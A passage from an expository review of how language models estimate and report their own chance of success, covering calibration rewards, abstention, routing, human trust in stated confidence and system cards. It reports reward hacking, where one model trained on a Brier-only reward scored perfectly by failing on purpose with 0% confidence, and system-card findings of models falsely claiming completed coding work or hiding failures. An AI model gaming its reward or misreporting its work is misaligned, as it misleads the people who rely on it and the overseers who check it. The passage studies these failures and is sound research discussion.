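This is positive exactly when p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper's figure of 2 is an error). At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The threshold is the same as for the coding contracts, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3.

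Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models of the time with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives the results with and without this check. The figures for wrong answers are each model's accuracy minus its score when the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the model.

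| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Most users would probably prefer GPT-5 with the check, which reduces wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7. The check would lower all four models' scores on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the check raised every model's score.

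Stating the penalty also helped without the check. It raised the models' scores by 0.03 to 0.20 points per question, so they could decline to answer some questions when they had a reason to. But they still answered too many. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by not answering any questions.

### Objections and other causes

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument about incentives but distinguishes two ways a benchmark can influence a model. Developers can use the benchmark as a reward during training, which changes the model directly, or only to decide which finished model to release. A list of benchmarks that reward guessing doesn't show how strong the second, less direct influence is.

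*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that better grading can't solve the problem because a language model can't detect that it lacks knowledge. On this view, a model would say "I don't know" only because a question resembled those that got that answer in training.

The evidence is against the strong version of this claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained, with a reward that scored an admission of uncertainty no lower than a correct answer. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, whereas abstaining at random would have left it at about 22%. The model may only have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as *Incentives or Ontology?* would predict,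 but that was enough to make its abstentions useful. The reward is flawed, though, because a model could get full marks by never answering.

Another limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely say how much a mistake would hurt them, so a model that avoids guessing when the question states a penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

The argument also doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, because it covers whether a model answers but not how sure the model says it is when asked. A model could answer every question, as the grading encourages, and say it is "about 30%" sure of its guesses without losing a point. Other causes may matter more for stated confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several, including human-feedback training that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and fine-tuning that concentrates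 the model's probability on fewer answers.

Rewarding only correct answers can also leave a model's stated confidence almost useless. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's expected calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time would get these figures by stating 100% confidence in every answer. On six other sets of questions, where training hardly changed the model's accuracy, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

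### Rescaling the estimates

The easiest remedy is to correct the model's estimates without changing the model. A tester collects estimates and outcomes from past tasks, fits a curve that maps each estimate to the success rate observed at that level, and applies the curve to new estimates. The correction can be as simple as subtracting a fixed amount. Another option is Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped curve that a few hundred outcomes are usually enough to fit reasonably well.

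Suppose an agent has succeeded at 60% of the jobs it rated 0.9 and 30% of those it rated 0.7. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.7 with 0.3 calibrates the estimates. A programmer who needs at least a 50% chance of success would then accept only the jobs rated 0.9, whereas the raw estimates would have justified accepting both groups.

Rescaling can't improve the ranking, because a curve that always rises keeps the estimates in the same order. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on whether its answers were right stated 100% every time. Rescaling would change every 100% to 63%, and a user still couldn't tell which answers to check.

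The correction also works only for the kind of task used to fit it. Damani and colleagues found a similar problem with a more elaborate correction, a second model trained to estimate whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on, but 0.24 on other kinds.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues also changed the training itself. In their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model works out an answer, writes about how sure it is and states a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

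R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the proof that the Brier score is proper gives the average of (q − y)² as (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best to state its real chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

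The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, a model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time averages −0.24, but it can get a perfect 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports what looks like this behavior. After training with a Brier-score reward, Qwen3-4B got only 0.13% of a set of mathematics problems right, but its calibration error of 0.006 and AUROC of 0.98 would, taken alone, place it among the best self-assessors on record.

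Adding a point for correctness to the log score doesn't reliably prevent a model from failing on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. A model that is 50% sure and reports that confidence scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while deliberate failure with 0% confidence scores 0. The Brier term avoids this problem because it never deducts more than the point a right answer earns.

RLCR's reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Their scoring can also take the form of 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, and t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Its average score is:

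q · y + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ · [1 + y − (q − y)²] = (1 + R)/2

Rewarding a model with R is thus equivalent to testing it at every threshold at once. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards from this family, and the one with evenly spread thresholds gave the best calibration overall.

The table shows Damani and colleagues' results on the kind of question used for training and, in the last two columns, on the six other sets. The second to fourth rows use the same trained model and differ only in where the confidence comes from.

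| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
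| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy, though the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers to those questions slightly better. Those probabilities take no extra work to obtain, and rescaling could have corrected their level. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for always stating 62.1% confidence. Its clearest advantage was on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC was well above that of every alternative. But its average calibration error there was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

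Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from writing about uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model not to write about its uncertainty, its calibration error on familiar questions rose only to 0.09. Telling the ordinary model to write about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, matching the second model, which ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

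Park and colleagues trained models to say whether they know an answer, and ran into the same incentive for models to fail on purpose. Their reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for a correct "yes" or "no" about knowing it. An honest attempt followed by "no" earns exactly one point on average, whatever the chance of success, so a model gains nothing by failing deliberately. The two questions are asked in separate conversations, so instead of using the usual gradient methods, the researchers made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy on both questions and moved the model towards the better ones.

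They measured the result with a version of d′ in which a hit is saying "yes" to a question the model gets right, and a false alarm is saying "yes" to one it gets wrong. Five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters started with scores of 0.04 to 0.64 and ended with scores of 0.89 to 1.02. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95, but the comparison is loose because these larger models answered over 85% of the questions correctly and the small ones only about half.

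### Training a model to solve or delegate

Yang and colleagues trained models to decide whether to solve a question or delegate it, instead of stating their confidence as a number. They labelled each question by whether the untrained model could solve it in five attempts, then compared two ways of teaching the model to predict the labels.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given output. In the simplest version, that output was only the label, "solve" or "delegate". In two others, it was an explanation followed by the label. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

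After training on labels without explanations, six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. The results varied widely: in mathematics, one model kept 2.1% and another kept 89.2%. When the training included explanations, the averages were between 82.6% and 90.5%. After reinforcement learning, they were 100.8% and 102.0%.

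This damage makes the original labels useless for judging the trained model. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions, learns the labels perfectly, and forgets so much that it can now solve only 27. It still chooses "solve" for the original 80. Its decisions match the old labels perfectly, but at least 53 of them are now wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore had every trained model attempt the questions again and scored its decisions against what it could now do. One model trained on bare labels matched the old labels better and better during training while its ability declined.

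Supervised training doesn't have to cause this damage. The table shows the mathematics results for several gentler versions. Macro F1 measures the quality of the decisions, and "kept" is the share of the original performance that remained.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, macro F1 | Kept | Qwen3-4B, macro F1 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 100% | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, smaller updates | 0.64 | 72.4% | 0.67 | 97.3% |
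| Supervised, only a small set of added weights | 0.73 | 99.0% | 0.62 | 100.1% |
| Supervised, penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.63 | 90.6% | 0.66 | 97.5% |
| Supervised, mixed with ordinary problems | 0.63 | 94.6% | 0.75 | 100.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 100.3% | 0.85 | 102.8% |

Some of these versions preserved nearly everything, but reinforcement learning still gave better decisions. A model can attempt about as many questions as it can solve and still choose some of the wrong ones. After supervised training with explanations from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Attempting everything would have been slightly better, with 81.8% of decisions right. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

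The skill carried over to new tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B attempted 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest in a separate set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. Models trained only on mathematics or science also made better decisions about Python problems. The best macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for one of the two smallest models and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the other.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned which problems are hard for everyone. On the Python problems, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success rate after the researchers adjusted for the success rate of another small model, OLMoE (correlations of 0.22 to 0.32). The correlations with OLMoE's success rate, adjusted for the model's own, were below 0.1. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but OLMoE comes from a different family than Qwen3. A close relative of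 Qwen3 would be a stricter comparison, since problems that are hard for one Qwen model are probably hard for its relatives too.

They then used the decisions to route mathematics questions between a small model and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that would run on a remote server. The random router sends the same number of questions to the large model as the trained router does.

| Who answers | Accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B |
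|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60% | 69% |
| Large model only | 86% | 86% |
| Untrained small model decides | 64% | 70% |
| Random choice | 65% | 72% |
| Trained small model decides | 73% | 80% |

Routing with the trained model scored about 8 points higher than routing at random, and each decision took roughly half a second. It still scored well below sending every question to the large model, so routing makes sense only when the saving justifies the lower score. The labels may explain part of this gap, because a mathematics question is labelled solvable if one of five attempts succeeds, but the small model gets only one attempt when it answers a user.

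### Training agents on the final outcome

A coding agent's confidence should be about the whole job, and the reward for that confidence can depend on whether the whole job succeeds. Hathidara trained the Qwen2.5-7B household agent this way. The agent attempted each task six times and, at every step, stated its chance of eventually completing the task. The main part of the confidence reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence stated at a step and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An outcome at step 30 therefore helps train the confidence the agent states at step 3. A separate term rewards the agent for completing the task.

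Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward. The table gives the range of results, with all AUROCs measured over the first three steps.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
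| Success rate of the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Calibration error fell mostly because training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share was so low because failed attempts last longer. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about the same Brier score as the worst trained agent.

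The ranking also improved, but by less. Most of that gain came from recognising which tasks would fail rather than which attempts at a given task were going badly, although only one of the four between-task gains was clearly larger than chance. The trained agents also recognised hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, with random sampling turned off, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step every time. Training raised the first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Training didn't make the agent worse at the tasks, but it also didn't help with choosing which tasks to run. If a user ran only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, about 36% would succeed with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones.

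Step position again explains much of the apparent foresight. Hathidara also trained on recorded attempts in three environments and compared the agent's confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The predictor's AUROCs were 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, and the trained agent's were 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. After the effects of position and length were removed, the agent's AUROCs were 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with roughly 0.5 before training. Training therefore added information beyond position and length, but the simple predictor still ranked steps better in two of the three environments.

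The form of the reward mattered little for ranking. Six ways of rewarding confidence gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882 in an online-shopping environment, while rewarding the task alone gave 0.559. In a second live environment, a text adventure game, the trained agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

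### Evidence from larger models

These training experiments all used small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models that most people use. When Hathidara repeated the household experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC again improved, from 0.697 to 0.729, but this test used fewer tasks.

Yang and colleagues' results are more mixed. In mathematics, reinforcement learning beat the best of the three main supervised methods by 0.11 and 0.15 in macro F1 for the two smallest Qwen3 models, but by only 0.01 and 0.02 for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. In science, the largest model did slightly better with supervised training on its own explanations than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning preserved the models' abilities well at every size, but its advantage in self-assessment may shrink as models grow.

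The available comparison of commercial models doesn't isolate the effect of training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* found that accuracy on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose clearly with stated confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but hardly changed with it for the other leading models tested. Post-training that rewards accurate confidence could explain this difference, but so could many other differences between the companies' models. GPT-5 was also one of the four models with negative scores in Kalai and colleagues' test with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy in mathematics can still guess far too often about facts.

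## Whether people can rely on a model's stated confidence

Training can make a model's estimates more accurate, but this helps users only if the model's replies convey those estimates and users act on them sensibly.

### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a coding agent gives a programmer 100 finished patches. Fifty are routine, and 90% of them work. The other 50 are tricky, and only 40% work. Reviewing a patch takes an hour and reveals any fault, while merging a faulty patch without review leads to five hours of repairs. If a patch has a probability p of working, skipping the review leads to an average of 5(1 − p) hours of repairs, so it saves time only when p is above 0.8.

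| What fails | What happens | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent states 90% for routine patches and 40% for tricky ones. The programmer merges the routine ones and reviews the rest. | 75 |
| The estimate | The agent states 90% for every patch. The programmer merges them all. | 175 |
| The wording | The agent estimates 90% and 40% but writes "The bug is fixed" every time. The programmer takes this to mean about 90% and merges them all. | 175 |
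| The user's decision | The agent states 90% and 40%. The programmer understands both figures but merges everything to save time. | 175 |

A programmer who had no estimates and knew only that 65% of the patches work would review everything and lose 100 hours. Good estimates save 25 of those hours, but a failure in the estimate, the wording or the decision can waste 75 more hours than having no estimates.

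### What people infer from a model's wording

Most chatbots answer without giving a probability, so users have to guess how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested how well people do this. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using the P(True) method for trivia. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

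Of the study's 301 participants, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well the models' confidence and these participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's token probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People reading its explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations mostly did not convey. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the answers.

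People also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. That expectation can't easily explain the gap in AUROC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

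The other 179 participants saw explanations in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations were long, short, or just the answer and this phrase. People's confidence rose and fell with the phrase, but it also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them recognise wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and phrase. Both figures are low partly because the phrases in this experiment were unrelated to the model's real confidence.

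Telling a model to sound unsure can also add errors to its explanation. Asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, for example where "not sure" came with a low probability. Among these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, this simulation reused existing ratings. No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to one over time.

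Better wording also didn't improve the participants' own answers to the exam questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if the user knows more than the model, can look the answer up or can ask somebody else.

Small differences in phrasing may also affect how much people rely on a model's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

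### When people see a percentage

A percentage is less ambiguous than a phrase, but people still have to decide how far to trust it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify photos as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

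In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same task. The researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos.

| | AI states 60% on average | AI states 70% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, no help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, with help | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |
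| Adoption of the AI's advice, no help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Adoption of the AI's advice, with help | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Noticed the miscalibration, no help | 29% | – | 26% |
| Noticed the miscalibration, with help | 76% | – | 74% |

People were about five points more accurate when the AI's confidence was calibrated than when it was ten points too high or too low. People working alone got about 65% of these photos right, so those with the calibrated AI probably got about 77%, which is better than the AI's own 70%.

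Without help, participants were no better than chance at noticing miscalibration when choosing among three possible descriptions. They received no feedback, but even with it, ten photos would be too few to distinguish an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, because the standard error is about 14 points.

The warning helped most people notice the problem but did not significantly improve their results. People who knew the AI was overconfident accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often. They lost trust in its answers as well as its stated confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. The warning may have contributed to this because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the AI's actual gap.

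More practice can help people judge when to trust a model's confidence. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people each completed 50 rounds in which they saw an AI's confidence, judged whether its answer was right and immediately learned whether it was. The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, participants' judgements were 55% accurate in the first ten rounds and 87% accurate in the last ten. They finished about as well as people whose AI had no overall bias. When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, participants' accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of participants largely failed to adapt.

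Li and Steyvers model this learning with an equation:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, and v is the probability the person infers from it that the AI is right. The person's general trust in the AI is b, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, b and w change in proportion to the error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. For people with the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. When the AI states 50% confidence, the last term is zero and v depends only on b, so this drop lowered v from 65% to 13%.

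Learning was unusually easy in this experiment. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, while real models often score between 0.5 and 0.8. Outside the experiment, a programmer may discover a faulty patch weeks later or never, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder.

Villavicencio and colleagues used uncertainty estimates from a real model. They asked 192 people eight medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could check the answers by searching the web or following links.

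| Display | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the displays did change people's behaviour. Compared with people who saw no uncertainty, those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often (on 73% of questions versus 67%), and those who saw a score for each step searched the web less often (25% versus 34%). The researchers suggest that the scores made people feel able to judge the answer without checking elsewhere. To reflect current practice, they did not select answers with accurate scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much accurate scores would help.

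Whether people follow an AI's advice also depends on how confident they are in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people. When the AI's answer differed from their first answer, participants switched to it 82% of the time if they were least sure of their own, and 36% of the time if they were most sure. This is sensible if people know when they are right, but an AI's confidence can also affect how sure they feel. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

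### Using estimates without showing them

A common objection to confidence figures is that they look more precise than they are. If an agent has fixed 80 of the 100 bugs it rated at 80%, its true success rate at that level could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%, so it has little reason to tell a user "83%" instead of "about 80%". Users also have to work out what a figure means for them, such as a 70% chance that an answer about a medicine is correct. The medical experiment suggests that more detailed figures don't necessarily make people more careful.

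Both problems come from showing the estimates to users, but a system can use estimates without displaying them. It can send a task to a person whenever the estimate falls below a threshold, which its operator could choose using a risk–coverage curve. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical version, in which the system outputs "I don't know" and the case goes to a clinician when the evidence conflicts or important information is missing. In the patch example, the agent could send the 50 tricky patches for review and merge the others. This would lose the same 75 hours as before, but the programmer wouldn't have to interpret any percentages.

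The estimates still have to be accurate. If the agent gives every patch 90%, all the faulty ones pass a hidden threshold of 80%. This is a serious problem for finished code, which the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study rated far too highly.

Users may also assume that anything the system doesn't flag is safe. In the example, five of the 50 unflagged patches are faulty. Users could review a random sample of unflagged work to see how common such faults are, and adjust the threshold accordingly.

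### Why good average calibration isn't enough

If the agent stated 65% for all 100 patches, it would be perfectly calibrated, even though no type of patch in the set works 65% of the time. Calibration describes a group of tasks, and any single task belongs to many groups with different success rates.

The mix of tasks can also change. If all of next month's patches are tricky and the agent still states 65%, it will be overconfident by 25 points, even though the agent hasn't changed.

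A correction based on the average can fail for the same reason. The models tested by Michael and colleagues were overconfident by nine points on average. Subtracting nine points from every estimate would not be enough on law-school logic puzzles, where the models got only 58.6% right. On school science questions, most of the models were already underconfident, so the subtraction would make their estimates worse.

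The user's own opinion can also change what a calibrated estimate means. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and correctly states 80% for each. The user is right on 70% of them, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When the user and the AI agree, the probability that both are right is about 90%. The AI's stated confidence of 80% is accurate across all the questions, but when the two disagree, the AI's answer has only a 63% chance of being right. The user should still prefer the AI's answer to their own, unless a mistake would be so serious that they need an 80% chance of being right.

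Calibration on exam questions is even weaker evidence that people can rely on an agent's stated confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that current calibration tests come from classification, where a model chooses among fixed labels, and miss many failures of agents. An agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check its work or ask for help.

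### What developers publish

A programmer would need calibration results for the kind of work the model will do in order to use its estimates well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers rarely publish even an overall calibration figure. Developers do publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests, and some of these cover the model's false claims about completed work.

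Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model is less likely than previous ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

OpenAI also tests for this kind of dishonesty. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception about coding and on the model's behavior when its search tool is broken, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests, but points out that the headline doesn't name the model used for comparison. A programmer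 would also need the actual rates, since "twice as likely" could mean 2% instead of 1%, or 40% instead of 20%.

Honesty about completed work is different from calibration. An agent that runs a test, sees it pass and reports that the bug is fixed may be honest but wrong, as Luo and colleagues' study of first checks showed.

System cards seem to give less attention to calibration and abstention. Neither appears in the headings of the first nine sections of the GPT-6 Astra card, and the only subsection listed under hallucinations covers cases that users flagged. Such cases can show whether a new model avoids known errors, but not how often its answers are right in ordinary use.

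Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the card's definition of honesty includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The summary also says the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But that comparison doesn't show how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence.

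Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer writing could help a model convey its uncertainty, but it could also make wrong answers more convincing.

Published scores may also come from settings that users don't choose. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note from OpenAI that its scores were the maximum at any effort level (the setting for how much work the model puts into a task). Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

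A more useful system card would show, for each kind of work, how many tasks the model rated at each confidence level and how many of those succeeded. It would also give the prompt and effort setting. If the card showed that bug fixes the model rated at 80% succeed half the time, a programmer could start by expecting half of such fixes to work, then adjust that estimate using results from their own codebase.

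## Whether self-assessment is part of general intelligence

A record of a model's estimates and results would help a programmer whatever general intelligence turns out to be. Google DeepMind's researchers go further and treat metacognition, which includes self-assessment, as something a general system needs. They don't set out the argument in steps, but it could run like this:

- A general system meets tasks that nobody built it for.
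- It will fail at some of them.
- To handle those failures well, it has to know which tasks they are.
- A general system therefore has to be able to assess itself.

### Testing the argument

A general system meets unfamiliar tasks almost by definition, and it will likely fail at some tasks. Morris and colleagues expect that a system must pass a very high share of benchmark tasks to count as general, but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are also uneven.

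The value of predicting failures depends partly on how common they are. If each failure costs $4, a system that attempts everything and succeeds 60% of the time loses an average of $1.60 per task, and perfect foresight would save all of it. At a 99% success rate, foresight would save only $0.04 per task. A more capable system might therefore need self-assessment less, although people tend to give better systems harder work.

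The claim that a system has to know which tasks it will fail is weaker. Suppose the programmer's agent works overnight on a copy of the codebase, and a thorough set of tests rejects every bad patch. A failed attempt then wastes only some computing time, so the agent can try every bug without predicting which ones it can fix. The claim holds when failures can do serious harm, such as damaging a live database, and no other check catches them in time.

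The argument also assumes that handling failures well is part of generality. Morris and colleagues measure generality by the range of tasks a system can do, so a system that did well on 95% of tasks would be very general even if it had no idea which tasks made up the other 5%. They seem undecided about the assumption, though. They call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality, but later ask, as an open question, whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to reach certain levels.

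### An outside predictor

Even if someone has to know which tasks will fail, it needn't be the system that attempts them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, a paper in *Nature*, predict a model's success without asking the model anything. Their collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and the method works as follows:

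1. The researchers wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5+, for what a question demands. Examples are logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the sheer volume of work. A further number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.
3. Fifteen models answered the questions.
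4. For each model, a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, learned to turn a question's 19 numbers into a probability that the model would answer correctly.

The scales also measure the models' abilities. An ability of 4 on a scale means the model correctly answers about half the questions at level 4, as long as they demand no more than level 4 on the other scales. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical school problem from GSM8K demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model answers 90.5% of that set correctly. Problems in the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demand around level 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answers 13.3% of them correctly.

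The table gives the accuracy of the predictions, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What was new to the predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The questions only | 0.84 | 0.01 |
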